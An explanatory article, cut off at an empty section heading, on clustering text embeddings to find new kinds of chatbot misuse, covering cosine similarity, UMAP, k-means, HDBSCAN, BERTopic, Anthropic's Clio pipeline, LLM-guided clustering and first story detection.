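# Clustering text embeddings to find new categories, and how far safety monitoring can rely on it

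## What clustering is, and why safety teams use it

Text clustering sorts documents into groups by similarity, without a predefined list of groups. Today, a language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meaning close together, and an algorithm then gathers neighbouring points into clusters. People use it to get an overview of customer feedback, news archives or scientific papers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to conversations with its chatbot, through a system that it called Clio in 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The company does this partly to learn what people do with the product and partly for safety, to notice kinds of misuse that nobody there had thought to look for.

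The standard tool against misuse is a classifier, a model trained or prompted to recognise one kind of content, such as phishing emails. It works from labelled examples or a written definition, so someone has to think of the harm first. Anthropic's post announcing *Clio* (2024) contrasts such top-down methods, which depend on knowing in advance what to look for, with bottom-up ones that start from the traffic. The difference matters a lot for a general-purpose chatbot, because no list of its possible uses is ever complete.

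Safety teams have too many conversations to read them all. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind that post, analysed a sample of one million. A reviewer reading one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to finish. Giving the job to a capable language model with an open question, such as "is anything wrong here?", is of limited help. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), models judging manipulative text did best when given a definition of the one manipulation at issue and worst when given no definitions.

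The prevalence of a category is its share of all texts. A method's recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million concern some new scam, a prevalence of 0.01%. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate finds 90 of them, but it also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Even this result assumes that someone has built a classifier for the scam; if nobody has, existing classifiers will catch it only by accident.

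Clustering can reveal that the scam exists, but it is a poor way to measure how common the scam is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises researchers to measure prevalence with classifiers and to use clusters for a qualitative picture of what each category contains.

### How closeness is computed

Clustering depends on a measure of how close two texts are. Here are three short texts with invented embeddings of two numbers each. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a readable meaning on its own.

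| | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Give me search keywords for a shoe shop | (4, 3) |
| B | What would people type into Google to find a store selling trainers? | (3, 4) |
| C | What does a dream about water mean? | (4, −3) |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The bottom is the product of the two lengths. All three vectors have length 5, so A and B score (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96, A and C score (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, and B and C score 0. An algorithm that had to form two groups would put A with B and leave C by itself. Counting shared words would give a different answer, since B shares two words with C ("what" and "a") and only one with A.

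Stanford NLP's *Dot products*, a textbook page on comparing documents by their word counts, gives the original reason for using the angle instead of the plain distance. Two documents with much the same content can lie far apart simply because one is longer. If B doubles to (6, 8), its cosine similarity with A is still 0.96, but its straight-line distance from A grows from 1.4 to 5.4, nearly the 6.0 that separates A from C. Many pipelines therefore scale every embedding to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so distance and angle rank pairs in the same order. This is convenient for k-means, an algorithm that divides all points among k centres to minimise squared distances to the centres.

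Stanford NLP's *Flat clustering* points out that different measures of distance yield different clusters from the same documents. With embeddings, the distances depend mostly on the choice of embedding model. A model that places texts mainly by topic may well put a question about spotting phishing emails beside a request to write one. That is fine for an overview of topics, but it is a serious mistake for a safety team, which needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

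The approach grew out of topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA, 2003), which treats a document as an unordered bag of words and a mixture of hidden topics. Grootendorst (2022) objects in *BERTopic* that the bag-of-words representation disregards how words relate in meaning. Sentence embeddings removed that limit and made the computation practical. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) cut the time needed to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours to about 5 seconds.

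### Classification, anomaly detection and search

Clustering has three close relatives, and they are easy to confuse because all of them can run on the same embeddings.

Classification assigns texts to fixed labels. According to Stanford NLP, it aims to replicate a distinction that a human supervisor has imposed, whereas clustering groups texts using only the distribution of the data. A text that a classifier labels "phishing" is supposed to be phishing, but the texts in cluster 212 are only similar to each other, and a person or program still has to work out what they have in common.

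*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) defines anomaly detection roughly as finding items that deviate strongly from the majority. A common method scores each text by its distance from its nearest neighbours and reports the texts with the highest scores. A high score is only weak evidence of danger, because harmless texts can also be unusual. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, lists rare topics, unusual styles and irregular grammar as forms of text anomaly, alongside harmful or abusive content.

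Search ranks documents by their similarity to a query or a known document, as a "more like this" button does. It is fast and precise if the searcher already has something to search for.

A harder case is one operator who uses four hundred accounts to mass-produce spam pages. Each account asks a chatbot for search-engine keywords about kitchen renovation. Marketing staff make requests like this every day, and no single conversation breaks a rule.

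A classifier that judges one conversation at a time lets all four hundred through, and it should, because a version strict enough to stop them would also stop every honest kitchen fitter. Distance-based anomaly detection does even worse, because the requests' embeddings are very close together and every account the operator adds makes the rest look more normal. Search would retrieve the whole set from one example, but nobody has a reason to try that example. Clustering groups the four hundred together because they are alike, and an analyst can come across a group of that size.

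The cluster is only a lead, because four hundred real kitchen fitters would produce much the same one. Most of the evidence that would distinguish real fitters from fake ones is outside the text: when the accounts were opened, whether their prompts share a template, and how regularly they post. In the real case of keyword spam that Tamkin and colleagues report, staff investigated the accounts before removing them.

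In anomaly detection, Pang and colleagues call this pattern a group anomaly, a set of items that is abnormal as a whole although each member may look ordinary. Their example is a densely connected set of fake accounts on a social network. They note that most methods, as of 2020, handled only single points. Clustering and anomaly detection therefore overlap more than their definitions suggest, since clustering can form the groups, but a person or a statistical test then has to decide which group is abnormal. A classifier or an anomaly detector has a better chance than clustering of catching a single extreme request from one person, because there are no similar requests to group it with.

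### Clusters and categories

A cluster is a group of texts that an algorithm puts together because their embeddings are close, while a category is a kind of content that people would recognise as one thing, whether or not an algorithm finds it. Often, a kind of misuse is present in the data but no cluster corresponds to it.

In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) argues that no algorithm could close this gap in general. The field has no agreed definition of a cluster, which Hennig considers reasonable because people cluster data for different purposes, and the purpose determines what belongs together. Real categories also may not show up in the data. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey so similarly that no method could recover the two groups from the answers. Hennig separates "realist" aims, where researchers want to discover a structure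 that exists, from "constructive" ones, where they only want a convenient division. Safety teams tend to have both aims, since they want to know whether there is a scam and also want groups they can browse.

Some categories of text cluster much less than others. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight anomaly detectors on embeddings from eight models, using six labelled datasets in which the unwanted class was thinned to about 3% of the texts. Each combination was scored by the chance that it ranks a random unwanted text as more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best combination scored 0.96 on email spam, 0.64 on hate speech and 0.56 on offensive tweets. Plots of the embeddings suggest that this is because spam sat in compact clumps while hate speech lay scattered among the normal texts, presumably because hate speech depends heavily on tone and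 context. The plots can mislead because they reduce high-dimensional data to two dimensions, and the tweet dataset held only 21 offensive examples. Still, the plots are consistent with the scores, and the gap between spam and hate speech is too wide to blame on sample size.

*Are Classes Clusters?* (Varekamp, 2021) tested the assumption more directly, on product reviews in 29 categories and news headlines in 40. Varekamp ran k-means with exactly as many clusters as there were categories, gave each cluster the label of its most common category, and measured the result by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of assignments that are correct. The best embedding model averaged 0.29, while a simple classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings reached 0.56. The embeddings therefore held enough information to tell many of the categories apart, but k-means, which uses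 no labels, produced clusters that often didn't match them.

The models in that test are now old, and each text was a single sentence or headline, so the absolute scores deserve little weight. Newer embeddings help. In *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings*, Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada (2024) found that most embeddings from large language models gave purer clusters than traditional methods, although bigger models were not consistently better. Clustering still works poorly when the distinctions are fine. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which studies illicit promotion (advertisements for illegal goods and services), reports that conventional clustering of word or sentence embeddings failed to separate one illicit trade from another. It worked better to have a language model propose a category name for each text and then use a second prompt to organise the names. This method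 found eight new categories, including usury and software piracy.

Mismatches also arise in a system that runs at scale. Anthropic warns users of its Insights data that one topic can be split across several clusters because Claude, which summarises each conversation before the clustering, describes the same behaviour in different words. For smaller topics, a single cluster may combine several distinct behaviours. The company adds that there is often no single best way to divide the data. Each conversation also goes into exactly one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span more than one topic. If someone spends an hour on a cover letter and then asks for help getting into an ex-partner's email account, the whole conversation may be filed under job applications.

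## How a pipeline turns documents into named groups

A full clustering pipeline has eight stages: sampling, summarising, embedding, reducing dimensions, clustering, naming, building a hierarchy and displaying the results. Most pipelines skip some of them. BERTopic, an open-source topic model from 2022, embeds documents without summarising them and names each cluster by its typical words. Clio, as Anthropic described it in December 2024, has a language model summarise every conversation, clusters the summaries, and has a second model write the names. A safety team needs to know what information each stage discards, because later stages can't recover it.

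### Sampling and summarising

Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways. The simpler method picks conversations at random with equal probability. The other picks random replies by the model, then keeps the latest sampled reply from each conversation and everything before it. This method makes a conversation with fifty replies roughly fifty times as likely to be included as a conversation with one, and it omits anything the user wrote after the latest sampled reply. The published results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, so they exclude business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through its API.

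An analyst can also narrow the sample by screening conversations. In Clio, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answers a yes-or-no question about each one. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic asked whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting.

Summarising replaces each conversation with a few facets, which are attributes such as its language or the user's request. A simple program can count the number of turns, which is also a facet. For most other facets, Claude 3 Haiku reads the conversation and answers one question in at most two sentences of English, leaving out names and other proper nouns. The answers keep the gist but lose the original language, the wording and most of the detail. This removes some evidence, because a scam that imitates a particular bank is described only as imitating a bank, and prompts built on one template may get summaries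 that no longer show the shared template.

The question put to the summarising model largely determines which conversations are grouped together. Summaries of the topic would describe a request to write a phishing email and a question about spotting one in much the same words, while summaries of what the user wants would clearly differ. By default, Clio has the model summarise the user's overall request, which suits safety work better than summarising the topic. Tamkin and colleagues mention the user's prompting style as another option, which would group the same conversations differently again.

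Without such a question, the clusters reflect whatever kind of similarity the embedding model captures. Benchmark results from Wang and Zhou (2026), in *LEDGER*, show how much this can matter. They ran k-means on 4,386 short commands to a digital assistant, using embeddings from a general-purpose model called E5, and matched the clusters to human labels in the way that gave the highest accuracy. With 11 broad domains as the labels, 93% of the texts were in the right group. With 102 intents, only 33% were. Matching 102 groups is harder than matching 11 with any embedding, so the difference between topic and intent doesn't explain the whole gap. On a second set of commands, accuracy fell only from 59% for 18 scenarios to 51% for 59 intents.

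### Embedding and reducing dimensions

Clio embeds its summaries with all-mpnet-base-v2, an open model that outputs a vector of 768 numbers per text. The vector gives the text a single position, so a text about two subjects has to lie near one of them or somewhere in between. Some pipelines therefore split texts before embedding them. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2025) divided 422 written reports of what people experienced under flickering light into 862 sentences. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break 90,048 support chats at the software company Oracle into almost 148,200 separate concerns. A customer whose virtual machine has crashed and who also can't reach the storage counts as two concerns.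 Splitting would also suit chatbot conversations that mix subjects, but for safety work it has the drawback that it would separate a harmful plan into the innocent-looking requests that make it up.

Some clustering algorithms work poorly on vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Grootendorst explains that as the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, which makes it harder to tell which points are close together. BERTopic therefore uses a method called UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. Clio clusters the full 768-number vectors and uses UMAP only to draw a map for analysts.

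McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive the method from topology, but they also describe it as two operations on a graph. The first finds the n nearest neighbours of every point, often with n = 15, and gives the link from point i to neighbour j a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the points and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights of all links from i add up to log₂(n), about 3.9 for n = 15. If a link has weight a in one direction and b in the other, the combined weight is a + b − ab. The second operation places the points in a space with few dimensions and moves them repeatedly, pulling linked points together in proportion to the link's weight and pushing randomly sampled points apart.

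UMAP loses density because the total link strength of 3.9 is the same for every point. A text surrounded by near-duplicates gets the same total as a text whose closest neighbours are only vaguely related. In effect, distance is measured in a different unit around each point, because UMAP assumes that the data lie evenly on some curved surface. The layout preserves which points are neighbours fairly well, but it preserves much less of how tightly a group was packed, which was the most suspicious thing about the four hundred near-identical spam requests.

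The number of neighbours, n, sets the size of the neighbourhood, and McInnes and colleagues warn that the method loses structure smaller than that. If n is 15, for example, each request in a group of eight scam requests can fill only about half of its neighbour list from the group, and the remaining links lead outside. A small n can instead make noise look like structure. When McInnes and colleagues drew points at random from a solid cube, which contains no groups, low settings of n produced some anyway.

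### k-means and HDBSCAN

k-means needs to know the number of clusters, k, in advance. It then tries to make this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

In the formula, xᵢ is the vector of text i, c(i) is the cluster that text i belongs to, and μ_c(i) is the centre of that cluster. The algorithm starts from k provisional centres and alternates between two steps:

1. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
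2. Move every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, so the process settles, though not always at the lowest possible J. Suppose the data are seven points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 and 30, and k = 2. Starting from centres at 2 and 10, k-means puts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and the other four points in the second, whose centre moves to 15. The clusters then stop changing, with J at 304. Starting from centres at 10 and 30, it puts the first six points in one cluster and 30 in the other, and J is 100. The second result has a lower J but is worse for most purposes, because it merges two obvious groups and uses a whole cluster for one stray point.

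McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, would call k-means partitioning rather than clustering because it assigns every point to a group, including noise. They also object that it implicitly assumes round, bell-shaped groups and that analysts exploring new data rarely know k, the number of groups. They recommend HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and can leave others unassigned.

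HDBSCAN first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are. The core distance of a point is the distance to its s-th nearest neighbour, where s is a small number set by the analyst. With s = 2, the point at 10 has a core distance of 1, because it has neighbours on both sides at that distance, whereas the point at 30 has a core distance of 20. The algorithm then replaces the ordinary distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

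d_reach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

This moves isolated points farther from all the others. The points at 3 and 9 remain 6 apart, but the distance between those at 11 and 30 grows from 19 to 20. A stray point can't connect two dense groups merely by lying between them.

The next step builds a tree of clusters by lowering a distance threshold and tracking which points separate. At a threshold of 20, all seven points are connected. Just below 20, the point at 30 separates from the rest. Below 6, the remaining points divide into 1, 2, 3 and 9, 10, 11, and below 2 these groups break up too. The minimum cluster size determines which of these separations count as splits. If it is three, losing the point at 30 doesn't count, because a single point can't be a cluster, but the division below 6 creates two new clusters.

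HDBSCAN still has to choose between the two small clusters and their parent, and it picks whichever persists longer. McInnes and Healy express density as λ = 1/distance and score a cluster by adding up the range of λ through which each point stays in it. Each group of three scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1. The parent scores 1/20 for the point at 30 and 1/6 for each of the other six, or 1.05 in total. The two small clusters together score 2, so HDBSCAN returns them and labels the point at 30 as noise. The user didn't have to specify the number of groups. But with a minimum cluster size of four, neither group could have formed a cluster. Similarly, a kind of misuse can't form its own cluster if a large corpus contains fewer examples of it than the minimum cluster size.

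On these seven points HDBSCAN is clearly the better choice, but Anthropic chose k-means for Clio. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods and found that k-means worked surprisingly well, because kinds of conversation shade into each other with few clear gaps. That reason makes sense, since HDBSCAN relies on gaps to separate clusters and may leave a great many conversations unassigned without them. k-means divides the data into manageable pieces even when there are few gaps, but the borders between the pieces are then partly arbitrary, so another run may not produce the same clusters.

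### Clustering on UMAP's output

HDBSCAN gives very different results before and after UMAP. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, a page in umap-learn's documentation, demonstrates this on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It scores each clustering against the true digits by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. k-means with k = 10 scored 0.37. HDBSCAN, run on vectors that a simpler method had reduced to 50 dimensions, assigned only 17% of the images to clusters. Its ARI was 0.998 on those images but 0.05 on the full set. After UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN with the same settings assigned 99% of them and scored 0.92.

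The improvement is real, but the ten digits form well-separated groups, unlike conversations. The same guide calls the practice somewhat controversial and warns that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can tear one group into several. HDBSCAN therefore measures density in a layout that UMAP has already evened out and pulled apart, so a gap there may not exist in the original vectors. The guide advises a larger n for clustering than for drawing maps, so that noise produces fewer false groups.

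k-means gains less from the combination. umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it a poor choice after UMAP, whose groups are often far from round. For text, a reply in GitHub's *Inquiry on Utilizing UMAP for Text Similarity and Clustering*, a thread on the software's issue tracker, expects UMAP to get a lot more of the data into reasonably fine clusters than density-based clustering of the raw embeddings would. It also says that there are no guarantees.

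### BERTopic and its keywords

BERTopic embeds each document, reduces the number of dimensions in the vectors with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN, and then finds words that distinguish each cluster. An analyst can replace any step without changing the others.

Earlier systems, such as Top2Vec, named a cluster by the words whose own embeddings lay closest to its centre. Grootendorst objects that a cluster found by density need not be a ball around a centre, so the words near the middle may misrepresent it. BERTopic instead joins all documents in a cluster into one long document and scores every word by a formula called class-based TF-IDF:

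W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

The first factor, tf(t, c), is how often word t occurs in cluster c. In the second, tf(t) is how often it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. If "keyword" occurs 200 times in a cluster and 250 times overall, it scores 200 × log(41), or about 743 with natural logarithms. If "the" occurs 600 times in the cluster and 30,000 times overall, it scores only about 173. The label is a short list of the top-scoring words. Because the list discards word order, a cluster of people writing phishing emails and a cluster of people reporting them could get similar labels.

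Grootendorst tested BERTopic mainly by topic coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's keywords occur together, on a scale from −1 to 1. On newsgroup posts, BERTopic scored 0.17, compared with 0.06 for the older topic model LDA and 0.19 for Top2Vec. On Donald Trump's tweets, it had the highest score of all the models, but only 0.07. Grootendorst treats these scores only as an indication. They measure the keywords, which can be coherent even when many documents are in the wrong cluster.

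HDBSCAN doesn't require a set number of clusters, but analysts often choose one anyway. BERTopic can repeatedly merge its smallest topic into the most similar one until it reaches a number the user has set. Beauté and colleagues tried many combinations of settings on their reports about flickering light and rejected any that gave fewer than 5 or more than 25 topics. For the main dataset of 680 sentences, they chose 15 dimensions, 20 neighbours and a minimum cluster size of 10, which gave 13 topics, excluding noise points. To get readable names, they gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, each topic's top keywords and a few short excerpts.

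### Clio from conversation to map

Clio relies much more heavily on language models. After embedding the summaries, it runs k-means with a number of clusters that grows with the sample size and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could pass without forming its own cluster. The system then drops every cluster with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy.

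For each remaining cluster, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from it and the 50 summaries nearest to its centre that belong to other clusters, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries are included to keep the name specific. Without them, the model might name a cluster of requests for gambling spam "write marketing content", which would also fit neighbouring clusters full of ordinary marketing. In a large cluster, the 50 sampled summaries may miss a rare kind of request. Clio uses another prompt to rate each name and description for privacy, and removes the clusters that fail.

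Thousands of names are too many to read, so Clio builds a hierarchy on top of them. For each new level it goes through the following steps:

1. Embed the name and description of every cluster, and use k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters.
2. Have Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, with some clusters from just outside it as context.
3. Have Claude remove duplicates among the proposals from different neighbourhoods.
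4. Have Claude assign every cluster to the best-fitting broader category, with the list of categories in random order so that position has no influence.
5. Have Claude rename each broader category according to what it now contains.

The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 at the top and one level in between, that factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters. Distance has only a secondary role here, since Claude makes the final assignments from names and descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and other standard methods for the hierarchy and got worse results. But Claude isn't given any conversations or summaries at this stage, so a base cluster with a misleading name will probably end up under the wrong parent.

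Tamkin and colleagues publish several examples from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. One of them, about a short promotional video, went through the levels like this:

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| User's message | Asks for a "sociel" media caption for a reel titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing?" |
| Summary | The user wants a caption for a reel on how digital marketing benefits small businesses |
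| Base cluster | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
| Intermediate cluster | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
| Top cluster | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

The summary corrects the spelling and changes video marketing to digital marketing. The base cluster's name leaves out the subject and keeps only the task. The top-level name mentions business again, though the base cluster presumably includes some captions unrelated to business, such as those for holiday photos. The mismatch is harmless here, but it shows how little a top-level name may reveal about a particular conversation. In the same set of examples, a question about what is "epistemologically real" and a question about reducing the load on a graphics processor share a top-level cluster called "Explain concepts and solve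 problems across diverse fields".

Analysts see the result as a tree or a zoomable two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by language, growth or safety classifier score, so a cluster with an innocent name may still stand out. UMAP (n = 15) computes the positions on the map, which don't affect how conversations are grouped. Most staff see only the aggregated clusters, but a few authorised employees can open the conversations behind them.

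The pipeline was cheap to run even at 2024 prices. Tamkin and colleagues estimate model costs of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, made up of $45.00 for summaries, $3.75 for naming clusters and $0.06 for the hierarchy. They assume conversations of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), a 100-token summary of each and 100 conversations per cluster. Because summarising accounts for 92% of the cost, summarising the same sample again to answer a second question would nearly double it. Clustering the existing summaries again with a different k would add only a few dollars per 100,000 conversations, for naming the new clusters.

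### Letting a language model guide the clustering

Clio uses language models before and after k-means, but k-means still groups the summaries by the distances between their embeddings. A growing line of research lets a language model influence that grouping. In *CLUSTERLLM*, Zhang, Wang and Shang (2023) gave ChatGPT sets of three texts that an embedding model had found hard to place, and asked whether the first was more like the second or the third. The question specified the kind of likeness that mattered, such as topic, intent or emotion. They used about a thousand answers per dataset to retrain the embedding model. They also asked whether pairs of texts belonged to the same category, which helped them choose how fine the clusters should be. The procedure cost about $0.60 per dataset. With E5 embeddings, accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on banking requests but stayed at 22% on emotions.

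Wang and Zhou compare this method with several later ones. IDAS has a language model write a label for each text, then clusters texts and labels together. Cequel turns the model's answers into rules that certain pairs must or must not share a cluster. SPILL and LeBoT have the model pick out which of a text's neighbours belong with it, then average their vectors. Wang and Zhou's own method, LEDGER, takes the 60 nearest neighbours of each text and has the model score, from 0 to 1, how likely each pair is to share a category. High-scoring pairs become links in a graph. A neural network then learns new embeddings by passing information along the links, so that if A is linked to B and B to C, A and C also move closer. Finally, ordinary k-means clusters the new embeddings.

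The table gives the percentage of texts placed in the right group when the embeddings come from E5. The last column is the mean over all seven datasets in the benchmark, including three the table leaves out.

| Method | Banking requests (77 intents) | Assistant commands (11 domains) | Assistant commands (102 intents) | Reddit posts (50 communities) | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means alone | 60.6 | 92.5 | 33.3 | 44.5 | 59.5 |
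| IDAS | 65.8 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 28.8 | 59.4 |
| ClusterLLM | 67.8 | 91.4 | 34.7 | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| Cequel | 59.2 | 81.3 | 34.1 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| SPILL | 70.9 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| LeBoT | 71.1 | 90.2 | 45.5 | 52.9 | 67.9 |
| LEDGER | 73.7 | 93.2 | 43.4 | 53.9 | 70.9 |

Guidance helps most where plain embeddings capture the wrong kind of similarity, and it adds almost nothing for broad domains, where they already do well. The IDAS row is the most relevant to Clio because its method is the closest to clustering summaries. Generated labels improved grouping by intent but worsened grouping by Reddit community, with no average gain over k-means alone. This suggests that rewriting texts before clustering can hurt as well as help. It doesn't show that Clio's summaries are useless, because the benchmark texts were already short, the language model was small (Gemma-4-E4B), and a long conversation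 needs some condensing before an embedding model can handle it.

Wording also affects the accuracy of these methods. In a test with another embedding model, LEDGER's mean accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.7% when Wang and Zhou added a description of the corpus and one sentence on what a category stands for. A more explicit instruction then lowered it by 1.5 points.

LEDGER is likely to be less useful in safety monitoring than in the comparison. Every method there received the true number of categories, which a team looking for unknown misuse wouldn't know. The language model judges only pairs that the original embeddings already place fairly close together, so if a category is scattered across the corpus, the model will compare few of its members with each other. LEDGER also needs six requests to the model per text, each covering ten pairs, while Clio needs one request per summary. Wang and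 Zhou reduce the number of requests by training a small network on part of the corpus and applying it to the rest, with little loss of accuracy in most cases. This works for texts similar to the training sample, but a new form of misuse may be unlike anything in it.

Other designs use a language model, rather than distances alone, to decide how texts are grouped. The study of illicit promotion described earlier had a language model name a category for each text and organise the names. Pattnayak and colleagues combine the two approaches in their support system. They first build clusters with UMAP and HDBSCAN, separately for each of seven areas such as storage or billing. When a new concern arrives, the system uses embeddings to shortlist the five most similar clusters in that area, and a language model either picks one or rejects them all. Concerns that fit no cluster wait in a pool until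 the model finds at least ten that belong together, and these become a new cluster. If a cluster becomes unusually spread out compared with its own past, the model divides it.

Pattnayak and colleagues report that their system's silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them, was more than double the baselines' scores. Compact, well-separated clusters score well even if the people in them had different problems. The pool is probably the system's more useful feature for monitoring, because it keeps texts that fit no cluster so that the system can examine them again, while k-means would have assigned each one to the nearest existing cluster.

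## How to tell that a category is new or growing

Clustering a single batch of texts doesn't show whether a cluster existed a month earlier. An emerging category is one that is new in the corpus or growing faster than chance explains, so finding one requires comparing batches from different times. The right comparison depends on what "emerging" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

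### Four meanings of "emerging"

Sometimes "new" means the first text of its kind. Such a text is hard to detect when its wording is ordinary. Suppose a fraudster invents a "safe account team" at a bank and asks a chatbot to write a friendly message from that team. Only the false claim that the team exists is new, so the request will probably be grouped with thousands of honest customer-service messages.

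"Emerging" can also describe a cluster of similar texts that did not appear in earlier batches. The category may still be old. If the minimum cluster size is ten and a category averages eight texts per weekly sample, it will reach ten in about 28% of weeks by chance, and each time it may look new.

A known group's share of a sample can grow even when the activity itself hasn't increased. In late December, people ask a chatbot for less help with homework and code, so recipes make up a larger share of a same-sized sample even if no more people are cooking.

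A known group can also keep its size while its content changes. For example, a cluster called "write product reviews" might get 200 texts every week. In March they come from hobbyists describing things they own, but by June half are requests for invented five-star reviews of one diet pill. A chart of cluster sizes would show a flat line, and the cluster's name would probably stay the same.

### First story detection

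Research on first instances goes back to Topic Detection and Tracking (TDT), a programme that ran competitions on news streams from the late 1990s until 2004. One of its tasks, first story detection, was to flag the first story about each new event, with a decision on every story as it arrived. The most successful approach, according to Wurzer and Qin (2020), in *How UMass-FSD Inadvertently Leverages Temporal Bias*, scores a document d by its distance from the most similar earlier document:

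novelty(d) = 1 − max cos(d, dᵢ), taken over all earlier documents dᵢ

The system flags d if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Suppose the three toy texts from the first section arrive in the order A, B, C. Text B, the second question about shoe-shop searches, has a novelty of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Text C, about dreams, is closest to A and has a novelty of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag C but not B.

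The University of Massachusetts built a well-known system of this kind that used weighted word counts. Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues report in *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines* that it called a story new if its cosine similarity to the nearest earlier story was below 0.21. Their error score combines misses and false alarms, where 0 is perfect and 1 is what a system can get by giving the same answer for every story. On six months of news, raising the threshold from 0.21 to 0.22 raised the score from 0.65 to 0.73, so a small adjustment changed the result considerably. In the official evaluation, which used other news, the score was 0.81.

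In 2000, James Allan, Victor Lavrenko and Hubert Jin argued that methods based on tracking could not do much better. Tracking means finding later stories about an event from an example. With perfect trackers, a system could detect first stories perfectly by tracking every event seen so far and labeling a story new if it matched none of them. Real trackers make mistakes that add up across events. Suppose a system follows 1,000 events, and each tracker wrongly matches one in 1,000 unrelated stories. If those errors are independent, the chance that no tracker matches a genuine first story is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the system misses 63% of new events. To miss fewer than 10%, each tracker could wrongly match only about one in 10,000 unrelated stories. But stricter trackers miss more follow-up stories, which then look new.

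Allan and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation using measured tracking errors, and their system's actual results fell within the predicted range. They considered a system good enough for many uses if it missed under 10% of first stories with 0.5% false alarms. Reaching that level would take a 20-fold improvement in tracking, which they saw no reason to expect after three rounds of the programme and years of earlier research on filtering documents. They concluded that better tracking wouldn't solve the task, but didn't claim that the task is impossible.

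*Examining New Event Detection* (Schanda, Sanderson and Clough, 2014) reports that accuracy hadn't improved significantly by the time the competitions ended. It also tests whether results improve when a system gets credit for finding any early story on a topic, not only the first. That would usually be enough for a safety team, which seldom needs the first text about a new scam and could use one from the same week. On news, the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, at the best threshold, was 0.29 when only the first story counted. It fell to 0.23 when any story from the first 30 minutes counted, and was still 0.23 with a window of two weeks. None of these gains was statistically significant. Schanda and colleagues suggest that a system that misses a topic once will miss it again, because later stories use much the same words. On 500,000 abstracts of medical papers, whose topics build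 up slowly, a window of 360 days cut the sum from 0.64 to 0.33. Misuse that spreads over months would presumably be more like the medical papers, but the news results suggest that waiting doesn't help if the method can't distinguish the new topic from old ones.

Later work improved speed more than accuracy. Hashing methods, which find a close neighbour without comparing a text to the whole archive, made first story detection practical on Twitter, but accuracy at that scale remained poor. When Wurzer and Qin ran the Massachusetts system again, its detection cost was 0.64 on 15,863 news stories, 0.70 on 278,108 stories and 0.80 on 1.5 million tweets. Even this performance was partly accidental, because the program didn't update the vector lengths of older documents as its word statistics changed. That made old documents seem more similar to new ones, which suppressed false alarms about long-running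 stories. Correcting this raised the cost on tweets to 0.87.

All these systems compared words. Embeddings should do much better, but errors will still accumulate as the archive grows, because some old text is more likely to lie close to a new one by chance.

### Following clusters from week to week

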